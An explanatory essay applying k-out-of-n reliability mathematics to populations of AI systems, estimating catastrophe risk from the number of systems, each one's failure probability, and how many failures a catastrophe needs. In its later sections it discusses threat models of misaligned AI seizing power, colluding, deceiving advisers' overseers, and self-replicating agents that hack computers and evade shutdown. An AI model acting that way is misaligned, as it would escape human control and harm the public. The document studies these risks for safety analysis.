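# k-out-of-n reliability models applied to populations of AI systems

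## What is a k-out-of-n model, and what does it say about AI systems?

Reliability engineering calculates how likely a machine is to fail from how likely its parts are to fail. One of its basic tools, the k-out-of-n model, describes a machine that has n parts and fails once any k of them have failed. The mathematics is fairly simple and about seventy years old. It also fits a population of AI systems if a part failing stands for an AI system acting in a misaligned way, meaning that it acts on aims its developers and users did not intend, and the machine failing stands for a catastrophe. The model then gives the chance of catastrophe based on three numbers: how many AI systems there are, how likely each one is to act that way, and how many must do so before the catastrophe follows. Somebody has to estimate or assume these numbers, which is most of the difficulty in applying the model to AI.

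### Components and structures

*Risk- and Reliability Analysis with Applications* (Huseby and Dahl, 2022), a University of Oslo course text, describes a system as a finite set of components that operate together. Each component is either working or failed, and so is the system. The structure function is a deterministic rule that gives the system's state for any combination of component states. Five components have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, and the structure function specifies whether the system works or fails in each.

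A chain is the usual example of a series system, because one broken link is enough to drop the load. A hospital with three backup generators, any one of which can power the wards alone, has a parallel system, which fails only when all three are out. An aircraft that can fly on any two of its four engines lies in between, since it survives the loss of two engines but not a third. The aircraft is a k-out-of-n system, and the chain and the generators are the extreme cases, where the system fails after one failure or only after all n.

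On a real aircraft, it may matter whether the failed engines are on the same wing. A k-out-of-n model ignores this because it depends only on the number of failures. Engineers have other models for cases where position matters, such as the consecutive-k systems that Akiba, Nakamura and colleagues describe, which fail only when k consecutive components fail.

Nearly all of the theory rests on one requirement, that breaking a component never repairs the system. Huseby and Dahl call such a system monotone. They prove that any monotone system, except the trivial ones that always work or never do, fails whenever the same components arranged in parallel would fail, and works whenever the same components arranged in series would work. Series is therefore the most fragile way to arrange a given set of components, and parallel is the sturdiest. This bound holds for each combination of failures separately,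 so it doesn't depend on any assumptions about probabilities.

### Does k count working parts or failed parts?

The bare phrase "k-out-of-n" leaves this open, and the literature uses it both ways. In Huseby and Dahl, in the textbook chapter by Hillier (2021) and in the lecture slides of Rausand, in *System of Independent Components*, k is the number of parts that must work, so a parallel system is 1-out-of-n. In *Arbitrary threshold widths for monotone symmetric properties*, a mathematics paper, k is a number of failed parts, and 1-out-of-n is a series system. (Off-by-one errors creep in easily as well. The verbal definition in that paper has the system fail when failures exceed the threshold; in the formula beneath it, reaching the threshold is enough.)

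Careful writers add a letter to show whether k counts working or failed components. *Exact Failure Frequency Calculations for Extended Systems* uses k-out-of-n:G, with G for "good", for a system that needs at least k working components. *Efficient multicut enumeration…* (Mohammadi, Sáenz-de-Cabezón and Wynn, 2017) uses k-out-of-n:F, with F for "failed", for a system that fails whenever k of its components fail.

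A k-out-of-n:F system, which fails once k components fail, is also an (n − k + 1)-out-of-n:G system. It still works after k − 1 failures, which leave n − k + 1 components working, and one more failure brings it down, so n − k + 1 is the smallest number of working components that keeps it up. Huseby and Dahl set the same rule as an exercise in duality, where swapping "working" and "failed" for both the components and the system turns a k-out-of-n structure into an (n − k + 1)-out-of-n structure. The table below shows the correspondence for five components. Its last column is an illustration that assumes each component fails independently with probability 0.1.

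| Failures that bring the system down | Counting failures | Counting working parts | Chance that the system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1-out-of-5:F (series) | 5-out-of-5:G | 41% |
| 2 | 2-out-of-5:F | 4-out-of-5:G | 8.1% |
| 3 | 3-out-of-5:F | 3-out-of-5:G | 0.86% |
| 4 | 4-out-of-5:F | 2-out-of-5:G | 0.046% |
| 5 | 5-out-of-5:F (parallel) | 1-out-of-5:G | 0.001% |

Someone who reads "two-out-of-five" without the letter may have either 8.1% or 0.046% in mind, which differ by a factor of about 177.

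The ambiguity is easy to miss in the most familiar example, two out of three, because the model is the same whether k counts failed or working components. ReliaWiki's *Voting OR Gate Example* pairs a fault tree in which the system fails if two of three components fail with a block diagram in which the system works if two of three work, and uses one reliability formula for both. The formula is the same because a three-component system that fails when two components fail needs 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 working components. The two ways of counting agree only when k is a bare majority of an odd number of components. From here on, k counts failures, and a k-out-of-n model without a letter means k-out-of-n:F.

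### Two assumptions behind the simple formulas

The structure function determines which combinations of component failures make the system fail. Calculating the system's reliability also requires the probabilities of those combinations, which in general take many numbers to specify. Five components, each either working or failed, have 32 possible combinations, so a full description takes 31 probabilities, with the last one fixed because they must add up to 1. Huseby and Dahl note that if the components may depend on each other and only their individual reliabilities are known, one can only put upper and lower bounds on the system's reliability.

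If component failures are independent, learning that one component has failed does not change the probability that another has. In physical terms, Rausand writes that after a failure the other components "continue to operate as if nothing had happened". Independence reduces the 31 numbers to five, one failure probability per component.

The other assumption is that the components are identical, meaning that they all have the same failure probability p. Components can be identical in this sense whatever their make, but two of the same make are not if one has a harder job that changes its p. Under both assumptions, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution, which also gives the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Adams, in *Binomial Distribution And The “k-out-of-n” Case*, a note from NASA's Kennedy Space Center, lists the same two conditions and does not cover common-cause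 failure, where one cause makes several parts fail together.

### Where the theory comes from

Lusser's law, named after the engineer Robert Lusser, gives the reliability of a series system as the product of its components' reliabilities, provided the components fail independently. Two components with reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.8 make a system with a reliability of 0.76, which is lower than either. Lusser's colleague Erich Pieruschka observed that with n equally reliable components, the product is one component's reliability raised to the power n.

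The mathematician John von Neumann took up the opposite problem, how to get dependable results from undependable parts. In his lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952; published in 1956), he proposed feeding the same information into several identical machines and accepting the answer that most of them return. If there are three machines and each is independently wrong with probability η, the majority is wrong when at least two of them are, which has probability 3η² − 2η³. When η is 10%, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time.

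The device that takes the vote can fail too, and von Neumann analysed the effect of its error probability, ε. If ε is one sixth or more, repeated voting pushes the output towards a coin toss. If ε is below one sixth and the error rate starts below one half, the error rate settles somewhat above ε. For example, voting devices that err 8% of the time hold it at about 10%. Von Neumann's first full construction also roughly tripled the number of parts for every further step in a calculation. He called it impractical and moved on to a design that carries each signal on a large bundle of parallel lines. The three-machine vote lasted, though, and Lyons, who analysed computers with triple redundancy and imperfect voting circuits, credited the original idea to von Neumann.

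In the same year, Moore and Shannon (1956) took a similar approach to electrical relays. In *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, they studied how to build reliable circuits by suitably arranging many relays with known probabilities of failure.

Birnbaum, Esary and Saunders (1961) then moved from particular circuits to coherent systems in general, which are monotone systems in which every component makes a difference in at least one situation. They considered an engineer who repeatedly replaces each component of a system with a copy of the whole system. For suitable structures, this drives the system's reliability towards 1 if component reliability is above a critical value, and towards 0 if it is below. For the three-machine vote with a perfect voter, the critical value is one half. This kind of redundancy can therefore make a system less reliable than its components, which is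 a risk when the components are AI systems of unknown quality. Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan later wrote the classic textbook treatment of the theory, in works including *Statistical Theory of Reliability and Life Testing* (1975).

### From machine parts to AI systems

Engineers use "system" for the whole, but an "AI system" is a single model or agent, which is a component in a k-out-of-n model. The whole here is the set of human and technical arrangements that stand between the behaviour of these AI systems and a catastrophe. When k is 1, one AI system acting in the wrong way is enough for a catastrophe. This is an any-one structure, which engineers call a series system and economists call a weakest-link case. When k equals n, every AI system must act that way. This is an all-must-fail structure, which engineers call a parallel system and economists call a best-shot case. Values of k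 between 1 and n give a threshold structure, where k may be a fixed number, such as three systems, or a fixed share of n, such as a third.

Huseby and Dahl's bound also applies to a given population of AI systems. Whatever the true structure is, the chance of catastrophe lies between its value if all the systems must fail and its value if any one failure is enough, provided that one more misaligned act never makes the catastrophe less likely. That condition might not hold, since two misaligned systems with opposed aims could get in each other's way. The bound also excludes catastrophes that would happen even if no AI system failed. For the five components in the table above, it runs from 0.001% to 41%, so knowing p alone does very little to narrow down the chance of catastrophe.

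An AI system fails in this model when it does what the catastrophe in question requires. A system that would help to disable a power grid but has no access to one is misaligned but has not failed. A system may fail with respect to one catastrophe and be harmless with respect to another, so each catastrophe has its own p. If an outsider uses a well-behaved AI system as a tool for an attack, that does not count as a failure, however bad the outcome.

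Being misaligned and acting on it are different events, and p is the probability of the second. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and that a misaligned system has a 5% chance of acting on it within a year. Then p is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1% for the year. If there are five such systems, independent of each other, and any one of them acting is enough to cause a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe that year is 4.9%. Using 20% as p would give 67% instead. Over several years p rises, but it cannot exceed 20%, because only a misaligned system can act on misalignment.

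### What counts as one system?

AI systems are harder to count than generators. An AI model is a file of learned numbers, called weights, and a developer can run any number of copies from the same file. Developers also replace old versions with new ones and sell several versions of a model family at the same time. So n may be the number of running copies, versions, families or developers.

The value of n depends on what is counted. For example, if three developers each had two model families, with two versions of each family in service and 10,000 running copies of each version, n would be 3 for developers, 6 for families, 12 for versions or 120,000 for copies.

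When n changes from the number of versions to the number of copies, p must change too. Suppose each of twelve independent versions has a 0.1% chance of failing in the period, where a version fails if at least one of its copies does. With an any-one structure, the chance of catastrophe is 1.2%. Applying the same 0.1% to each of the 120,000 copies would make catastrophe practically certain, with 120 expected failures, even though the systems are the same. If the copies are independent, a 0.1% chance for a version corresponds to about one in ten million for a single copy, which again gives a 1.2% chance of catastrophe.

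The choice of unit also determines which of the two assumptions is harder to justify. Copies of one version run on the same weights, so it is reasonable to give them the same p in similar jobs, but they also share any flaws. If the model is misaligned, all 10,000 copies are, and only whether each copy acts on the misalignment can vary. Separate developers are more plausibly independent, but there is little reason to expect the same p from each.

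For a threshold structure, k also needs recounting. Suppose someone judges that a catastrophe requires three misaligned systems acting together. If "systems" means copies, any three of the 120,000 are enough, and all three may come from the same version. If it means systems from different developers, all three developers in this example must each produce a misaligned system, so the structure becomes all-must-fail.

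## How does risk change as independent, identical AI systems are added?

Adding an AI system to the population makes a catastrophe more likely if one misaligned system is enough to cause it, and less likely if all of them must fail. For thresholds in between, the risk can rise or fall, depending on whether k, the number of failures needed, grows with the population. If the systems fail independently with the same probability p, short formulas give the exact changes in risk.

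In the calculations below, a system is a separately trained model. All its copies together count as one component because they share any flaws and so are unlikely to fail independently. Most of the examples assume p = 0.1 to keep the arithmetic readable.

### The three formulas

In an any-one structure, the only way to avoid catastrophe is for all n systems to behave. Each behaves with probability 1 − p. Because they are independent, the probability that all of them behave is the product (1 − p)^n, and the rest is the chance of catastrophe:

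P(at least one fails) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of five systems fails with probability p = 0.1, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Multiplying the number of systems by p gives an estimate that is never too low, and it is close when p is small and there are not too many systems. For a hundred systems with a 0.1% chance each, the exact figure is 9.5% and multiplication gives 10%.

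In an all-must-fail structure, the failure probabilities themselves multiply:

P(all fail) = p^n

Five systems with p = 0.1 now give 0.001%. Rausand derives both results for fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of simpler events. An OR gate in such a tree is the any-one case and an AND gate is the all-must-fail case. (His AND-gate formula for m events has a stray "1 −" in front of the product. The two-event formula just above it is right.)

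For a threshold structure, let X be the number of systems that fail. The chance that three particular systems out of five fail and the other two behave is 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.00081. There are ten ways to pick the three, so the chance of exactly three failures is 0.0081. In general, with C(n, i) for the number of ways to pick i systems out of n, the chance of exactly i failures is C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i). Catastrophe follows if there are k failures or more, so its probability is the sum of these terms:

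P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), for i from k to n

*Redundancy That Works* (Bányai, 2025), a review of k-out-of-n models in logistics, gives the same sum for the number of working parts. Setting k to 1 gives the any-one formula, and setting it to n gives the all-must-fail formula.

The table gives the chance of catastrophe under four structures when p is 0.1. All the entries are illustrations.

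| Systems (n) | Any one fails | At least three fail | More than half fail | All fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.00001 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.070 | 0.0001 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 11 | 0.69 | 0.090 | 0.0003 | 10⁻¹¹ |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.323 | 0.0000007 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.888 | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻⁵⁰ |

At n = 5 the two middle columns agree, because three is a majority of five. By n = 50 at least three failures are almost certain, while the chance of a majority failing is negligible. The smallest entries follow from the arithmetic, but a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ isn't credible for anything people build, since even a tiny chance that all the systems fail for one shared reason would be far larger.

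### What one more system does

One rule explains whether each column rises or falls. Suppose that X of n systems fail, and we add another that fails with probability p.

If k stays the same, catastrophe can now happen in two ways. Either at least k of the old systems fail, as before, or exactly k − 1 of them fail and the new one supplies the missing failure. The two cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add up:

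new risk = P(X ≥ k) + p × P(X = k − 1)

If k rises by one along with n, catastrophe needs at least k + 1 failures among the old systems, or exactly k of them plus the new one. The chance of the first is P(X ≥ k) − P(X = k), and the chance of the second is p × P(X = k). Together they give:

new risk = P(X ≥ k) − (1 − p) × P(X = k)

The risk rises by p × P(X = k − 1) if adding a system leaves k unchanged, and falls by (1 − p) × P(X = k) if it raises k. The value of p affects the size of the change but not its direction.

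This proof considers separately the cases where one chosen component works and where it fails. Engineers call this method pivotal decomposition, and Rausand remarks that it is just the law of total probability. In their *STK3405* lecture slides, Huseby and Dahl use it to derive the reliability of a two-out-of-three system from the reliabilities of a two-component series system and a two-component parallel system.

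An example from Adams can be extended to show that adding a unit may lower or raise risk. A military planner has eight helicopters for a rescue that needs six, and expects each to work with probability 0.8. The mission succeeds with probability 79.7%. It fails if three or more helicopters fail, so n is 8, k is 3, p is 0.2 and the risk is 20.3%. Suppose the planner gets a ninth, equally reliable helicopter. If the rescue still needs six, the mission fails only if at least four helicopters fail, so k rises to 4 and the risk falls to 8.6%. If the planner instead takes on a larger rescue that needs seven, k stays at 3 and the risk rises to 26.2%.

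Adding an AI system lowers the risk of catastrophe if the catastrophe now requires one more failure than before. It raises the risk if the same number of failures is still enough, because there is one more system that could fail.

The rule holds under weaker assumptions than the formulas. The existing systems don't have to be identical or independent of each other, provided that P(X = k) and P(X = k − 1) are the correct probabilities for them. Whether the new system is independent of the others affects the size of the change in risk but not its direction. With k unchanged, an extra system can add a failure needed to reach k but cannot remove one, assuming that it doesn't change the others' behaviour and cannot stop them if they misbehave.

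### When the threshold is a fixed number

If k is a fixed number, such as three, each added system raises the risk. The expected number of failures, np, eventually exceeds any fixed k, so the risk tends to 1 for any nonzero p. A smaller p or a larger k increases the number of systems needed to reach a given level of risk.

Risk approaches 1 differently when k = 1 than when k is larger. When k = 1, the first system adds the most risk. With p = 0.1 it adds 10 percentage points, the second adds 9, and the twentieth adds only 1.4, because by then a catastrophe is already likely without it. With k = 3, the first two systems add nothing and the third adds 0.1 points. The twentieth and twenty-first add the most, about 2.9 points each, and the risk passes one half at the twenty-seventh. A population can therefore grow for quite a while under such a threshold without visible harm, and that experience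 is very little evidence of how much risk the next ten systems will add.

When failures are rare, the risk also grows faster than the population. With p = 0.1% and k = 3, the risk is 0.015% for a hundred systems and 0.113% for two hundred, about seven and a half times as much. This is because the number of possible groups of three grows roughly with the cube of n, so doubling a large population multiplies it by about eight. If one failure is enough, the same doubling raises the risk from 9.5% to 18.1%, slightly less than twice as much. A fixed threshold of three is far safer at both sizes, but its relative advantage shrinks as n grows.

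### When the threshold is a share of the population

If catastrophe requires a fixed share of the systems to fail, k rises with some additions and stays the same with others. For example, if the share is a strict majority and p = 0.1, catastrophe among nine systems requires five failures, and the risk is 0.089%. Adding a tenth system raises the requirement to six, and the risk drops to 0.015%. Adding an eleventh leaves the requirement at six, and the risk rises to 0.030%. The risk in this example falls overall but rises at some steps, so comparing only two neighbouring sizes could give the wrong trend.

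Comparing odd sizes only removes the zigzag. Going from 2m + 1 systems to 2m + 3 means applying the rule twice, once with k rising and once with k unchanged. After some cancelling, the net change in risk is:

C(2m + 1, m) × p^(m + 1) × (1 − p)^(m + 1) × (2p − 1)

The sign of the change depends only on the last factor, 2p − 1, because the others are all positive. Adding two systems therefore lowers the risk when p < 0.5 and raises it when p > 0.5. When p is exactly 0.5, the chance that a majority fails is one half for every odd n.

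This is Condorcet's jury theorem from 1785, with "fails" in place of "votes correctly". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes it as the first and simplest jury theorem. It states that if voters are independent and each is right with the same probability p above one half, a majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, note that the limit follows easily from the law of large numbers, while the steady improvement is harder to prove and relies on a recursive formula, which is the one above. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) also uses this formula to prove the limit, by showing that the gains from enlarging the group beyond one voter add up to exactly 1 − p.

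The law of large numbers also applies to other threshold shares. As n grows, the proportion of systems that fail approaches p, so the risk that this proportion reaches the threshold share s tends to 0 if s is above p and to 1 if s is below p.

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the conclusion that crowds are infallible is incorrect in almost all real applications, because its premises about independence and competence cannot both be justified. A claim that a huge population of AI systems is perfectly safe because p is below the threshold share would rest on the same kind of premises, so it should be doubted for the same reason.

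### How quickly the risk falls below the share

For a threshold share s above p, the chance that at least a share s of the systems fail satisfies:

P(X ≥ sn) ≤ exp(−n × D), where D = s × ln(s/p) + (1 − s) × ln((1 − s)/(1 − p))

D is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between a coin that lands heads with probability s and one that lands heads with probability p. It is zero when s equals p and grows as the gap between them widens. The inequality is a Chernoff bound. *A survey of Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds* (Gerbessiotis, 2025) collects the original results and many variants.

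For p = 0.1 and a share of one half, D is 0.5 × ln 5 + 0.5 × ln(5/9), or about 0.511. Since exp(−D) is 0.6, the bound is 0.6^n, which falls by 40% with each added system.

One proof needs only the binomial theorem. Mulzer (2018), in *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications*, credits it to Chvátal. The chance that at least half of the systems fail is a sum of binomial terms, with i running from n/2 to n. Multiply each term by τ^(i − n/2), where τ is any number above 1. This makes no term smaller, because i is at least n/2. Next, add the corresponding terms for all the smaller values of i, which makes the total larger still. The binomial theorem turns this complete sum into a closed form:

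(pτ + 1 − p)^n / τ^(n/2)

Every τ above 1 gives a valid upper limit on the risk, so we can choose the τ that makes the limit lowest. For p = 0.1, that is τ = 9. The numerator is then 1.8^n and the denominator is 3^n, so the limit is 0.6^n. For a general share s, the same method gives exp(−nD).

The bound overestimates the risk. With eleven systems it gives 0.36%, about 12 times the true figure of 0.03%. With 101 systems it gives about 4 × 10⁻²³, about 34 times the true figure of roughly 1 × 10⁻²⁴. These errors are small compared with the fall in risk between the two cases, which is about twenty powers of ten. *Tight Bounds on the Binomial CDF, and the Minimum of i.i.d Binomials* (Zhu, 2025) provides a matching lower bound, so D is the correct rate for large n.

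Adding systems reduces risk much more slowly when p is close to the threshold share. With p = 0.1, bringing the bound below one in a million takes 28 systems if the threshold is half of them, 69 if it is a third, and 312 if it is a fifth. With p = 0.4 and a threshold of half, it takes 677. The limit as n goes to infinity is therefore a poor guide for a handful of AI developers, each counted as one component, and it is better to calculate the exact binomial sum.

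Lowering p greatly reduces the risk under such a threshold. *Tight Sample Bounds for Renyi and Min-Entropy Estimation* (2026) gives a simpler lower bound on D, s × (ln(s/p) − 1). Substituting this into the bound gives an upper limit on the risk proportional to p^(sn). With ten systems and a threshold of one half, making each system ten times less likely to fail reduces that limit by a factor of 100,000, because the threshold requires five failures and each is ten times less likely. In the any-one case, the same improvement reduces the risk by at most a factor of ten.

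### What happens when p is above the share

With p = 0.6 and a strict majority threshold, the risk rises from 60% for one system to 64.8% for three, 68.3% for five, 75.3% for eleven and about 98% for 101. Mulzer also proves the lower-tail Chernoff bound, which limits the chance that far fewer systems fail than expected. For the same p and threshold, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most exp(−n × 0.0204). It therefore also falls exponentially as systems are added, but slowly because 0.6 is close to 0.5.

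With a share threshold, adding systems therefore pushes the risk toward zero if p is below the threshold and toward 100% if p is above it. In a large population, even a fairly small difference between p and the threshold makes the risk very low or nearly certain. Suppose someone is unsure whether p is 0.4 or 0.6. With one system, the risk is 40% or 60%, but with 101 systems it is about 2% or 98%. Adding systems doesn't resolve the uncertainty about p, and if both values seem equally likely, the overall risk is 50% at every odd population size.

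### Repeated exposure

All these figures are for a single period, such as a year. In the any-one case it is easy to extend them. To get through T periods without a catastrophe, n systems must behave T times each, which makes nT good outcomes in a row:

P(catastrophe within T periods) = 1 − (1 − p)^(nT)

For a given p, the total risk depends only on nT, the number of systems multiplied by the number of years. Five systems running for four years carry the same risk as twenty systems running for one year, which is 88% when p is 0.1 a year. Rausand gives the equivalent formula in continuous time. If each of n components in series fails at a constant rate λ, the system survives until time t with probability exp(−nλt). If the number of AI systems changes over time, the total number of system-years replaces nT. With p = 1% a year, a population of five systems in the first year, ten in the second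 and twenty in the third accumulates 35 system-years and a total risk of 30%.

Small failure probabilities can add up to a large risk this way. Adams finds that a vehicle with a 1 in 400 chance of failing on each mission has only a 77.9% chance of completing 100 missions. To keep the total risk below 1% over ten years with twelve AI systems, each system could have at most about a 1 in 12,000 chance of failing each year.

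The formula assumes that each period is independent of the others. Adams makes this explicit for the vehicle, which returns to its specifications before each mission. An AI system that behaved last year because it is well aligned will probably behave this year for the same reason, so its years are not independent. In the earlier example of five systems, each has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned one has a 5% chance per year of acting on it, so p is 1% in the first year. Over fifty years the formula would give a risk of 92%. The correct figure is 64%, and it can never exceed 67%, which is the chance that at least one of the five is misaligned. Over ten years the gap is smaller, 39% against 34%.

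When several systems must fail, the risk over many periods also depends on whether they must fail in the same period. Suppose that all five systems must fail, with p = 0.1 a year for each. If operators detect and repair each failure by the end of the year, all five must fail in the same year, and the risk over ten years is about 0.01%. If a failed system stays failed, as might happen if it acts against its operators without being noticed, each system has a 65% chance of failing at some point in the ten years, and there is a 12% chance that all five will.

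Rausand's results for average time to failure lead to the same conclusion. With constant failure rates and no repair, five components in parallel last on average only about 2.3 times as long as one, because the second component adds half of a single component's average lifetime, the third adds a third, the fourth a quarter and the fifth a fifth. A system that needs two of its three components lasts on average only five sixths as long as a single component. The system is less likely to have failed than a single component until each component's probability of having failed reaches one half, and more likely after that.

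If failures are lasting and a population of AI systems fails when a majority of its systems have failed, adding systems can lower the risk over a short horizon and raise it over a long one. With p = 0.1 a year, the chance that a given system has failed passes one half in the seventh year. Eleven systems have a lower risk than three over one year (0.03% against 2.8%) but a higher risk over ten years (85% against 72%).

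## Does a catastrophe need one misaligned system, several, or all of them?

The formulas take k as given, so an analyst has to work it out from how the harm would occur, and its value differs between kinds of catastrophe. Economists named the two extreme cases in the 1980s, when they studied similar questions about dikes.

### Weakest links and best shots

A public good is something that everyone in a group enjoys once it exists, whoever provided it, such as protection from floods. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount available is the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules matter too. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount available equals the smallest contribution. If each resident of a circular island builds a stretch of dike, the lowest stretch determines the whole island's protection. Under the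 best-shot rule, the amount equals the largest contribution. This rule tends to apply when there is a single prize of overwhelming importance and anyone's effort might secure it.

To match these rules to structures, let an AI system contribute 1 if it behaves and 0 if it fails. The smallest contribution is then 0 if any system fails (the any-one structure), and the largest is 0 only if every system fails (the all-must-fail structure). In a correction with the same title, Hirshleifer (1985) gave a formula for cases between the weakest link and the plain sum. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and takes a weighted sum. Putting all the weight on the kth smallest contribution gives a threshold structure, because that contribution is 0 exactly when at least k systems have failed.

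The labels "best-shot" and "weakest-link" depend on which side they describe. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016) explain in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* that terrorists who attack a country need only one success, so they have a best-shot problem, while the intelligence agencies have a weakest-link problem. When the agencies hunt the terrorists, the labels swap. Here they always describe the side trying to prevent the catastrophe.

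In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applied Hirshleifer's cases to computer systems that depend on the efforts of many programmers and administrators. In the weakest-link case, he found that larger groups produce less reliable systems if some people find effort more burdensome than others do, because reliability depends on whoever finds it most burdensome. If everyone is identical, the size of the group makes no difference. In the k-out-of-n formulas, the number of components matters even when they are identical, because each can fail independently. A hundred equally careful developers would therefore be more likely than one to produce at least one misaligned system.

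Hirshleifer also found that when contributions are voluntary, people underprovide the good considerably less under the weakest-link rule than under the ordinary sum, and more under the best-shot rule. If one good AI system is enough to protect everyone, each developer has a reason to leave the work to others. So p may depend on k. An all-must-fail structure is safest for a given p, but it may also give developers the least incentive to keep p low.

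### Which catastrophes fit which structure?

An engineered pandemic is the clearest candidate for k = 1. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an AI that secretly prepares an attack and then releases a highly contagious, lethal virus. It argues that a single superintelligent agent, meaning one far more capable than people, could choose an attack that is hard to stop even if other superintelligent systems help the defenders. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that biological attacks are hard to stop because the pathogen keeps copying itself during the long time it takes to develop a cure. It also argues that infrastructure is hard to defend because defenders have to patch every vulnerability, while an attacker needs only one that they missed.

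*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) gives a less pessimistic account of computer networks. An intruder may have to get past a firewall, antivirus software and a monitor for unusual activity, and a misstep at any stage could foil the attack. A single vulnerability is sometimes enough, mostly in services that give users direct access to core systems or data.

These obstacles make a lone attacker less likely to succeed, which lowers p. They don't change k, which counts AI systems. Suppose ten systems each have a 1% chance of attempting an attack, and each attempt must pass three layers of defence, each of which independently stops half of the attempts that reach it. Then p falls from 1% to 0.125%, and the risk of at least one successful attack falls from 9.6% to 1.2%. A layer raises k only if it is itself an AI system that must also misbehave for the attack to get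 through.

Seizing power would probably take more than one misaligned system. AI systems that tried to take control of a country would face its police, its armed forces and all the AI systems that still worked for other people. The number of opposing AI systems grows with the number in use, so k is better described as a share of n than as a fixed number. Nobody has measured that share, so a figure such as a third or a half would be a guess.

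A share threshold also assumes that the misaligned systems work together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says they might, even if no one programs them to, because collusion is rational for two AIs that can both achieve their goals more easily by cooperating at people's expense. If their goals conflict, or if they can't trust each other, it would take more of them to cause a catastrophe.

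A catastrophe is more plausibly a matter of some fixed number of misaligned systems if the obstacles they face do not grow with the total number of AI systems. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models misaligned agents that break into computers to run more agents. A successful attempt adds an average of κ agents for each agent taking part, while shutdowns, detection and exhausted budgets remove a fraction μ of the existing agents in each round. The group grows if an attempt's probability of success is above μ/κ.

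If the agents work alone, each agent's chance of success does not depend on how many there are. Whether the group grows on average then does not depend on its starting size, so there is no critical size. If the agents collaborate, each agent's chance of success can rise with the size of the group. This can create a critical size, below which the group shrinks and above which it grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

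The critical size serves as k here, counted in running agents rather than trained models. Crawley and Tanaka present their model as a toy theory and do not claim to predict real populations precisely. It assumes that defenders remove the same fraction of a large group as of a small one. If large groups are easier to detect, the critical size would be higher or might not exist.

Losing all trustworthy AI advice may require every system to be misaligned (k = n). Suppose a government asks five AI systems whether a new model is safe to release. The model is unsafe, but each system independently has a 10% chance of saying it is safe. If officials can verify a correct argument once they see it, as with a mathematical proof, one honest system is enough to prevent the mistake. All five must then deceive them, and the risk is 0.001%. If officials cannot verify the argument and follow the majority,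 three dishonest systems are enough to mislead them, and the risk is 0.86%. Officials could restore k = n by holding back the model whenever the five systems disagree, but they would have to be willing to act on that disagreement, which would occur 41% of the time in this example.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that safety schemes that set AI systems against each other tend to rely on the systems having different objectives. Collusion immediately undermines these schemes. Five advisers that coordinate their answers offer much less protection than the calculation suggests.

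Some catastrophes need no misaligned system. In a scenario from *Against racing to AGI* (2025), every AI system does what its users intend, but competition pushes people to rely on AI more and more until humans no longer control society. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* argues that even capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can together produce disastrous outcomes. These risks add to those in the k-out-of-n model, and the two may not be independent. *Against racing to AGI* notes that catastrophic misuse might become more likely if we learned that a takeover by misaligned AI is unrealistic.

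The same population may face catastrophes with different values of k. Imagine ten systems that each independently have a 0.1% chance of releasing a pathogen and a 10% chance of joining an attempt to seize power. If one release is enough to cause a pandemic, the risk of a pandemic is 1.0%. If seizing power takes more than half the systems, the risk of a seizure is 0.015%. The pandemic is almost seventy times as likely as the seizure, even though each system is a hundred times less likely to release a pathogen than to join the attempt.

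### Does one bad project doom everyone, or does one good project save them?

The debate over how many organisations should build the most advanced AI is a direct dispute over k. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, tentatively argues against centralising the West's development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across most kinds of thinking. Its main reason is that a single project would concentrate too much power.

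A commenter on the note compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn of possible AIs, some aligned and some misaligned. The note had largely left out this argument. Each project is another draw, and one bad draw could be catastrophic. If the risk is 5% per draw, the total risk is 23% for five projects and 40% for ten.

This argument depends on k = 1, which the commenter defends by claiming that destruction is easier than protection. People die easily, and threats against them and their families might be enough to extort control. Terrorists often succeed in causing harm, and engineered pandemics and autonomous weapons seem to favour attackers. On this view, having an aligned AI three months before somebody else builds a misaligned one doesn't help much. The commenter concedes that killing everyone with current technology would be pretty hard. The commenter also thinks some defences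 would work, but that most of them look a lot like central control of AI development.

Both authors replied. One pointed out that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, and was more worried about a misaligned AI without rivals than about one surrounded by powerful aligned systems. The other argued that one responsible project could change the situation for everybody. It might find and share an alignment method that keeps working for more capable AI, show experimentally that standard training produces power-seeking AI, or develop safety practices that are commercially viable for its competitors. The commenter doubted that companies would give valuable intellectual property to their rivals.

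The author who made the case for one good project thinks a good project outweighs a bad one by a large margin at current capabilities and will for the next few years, but concedes that this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world. In the model, k would fall towards 1 as AI becomes more capable. The author's note came out in December 2024, so some of those few years have already passed.

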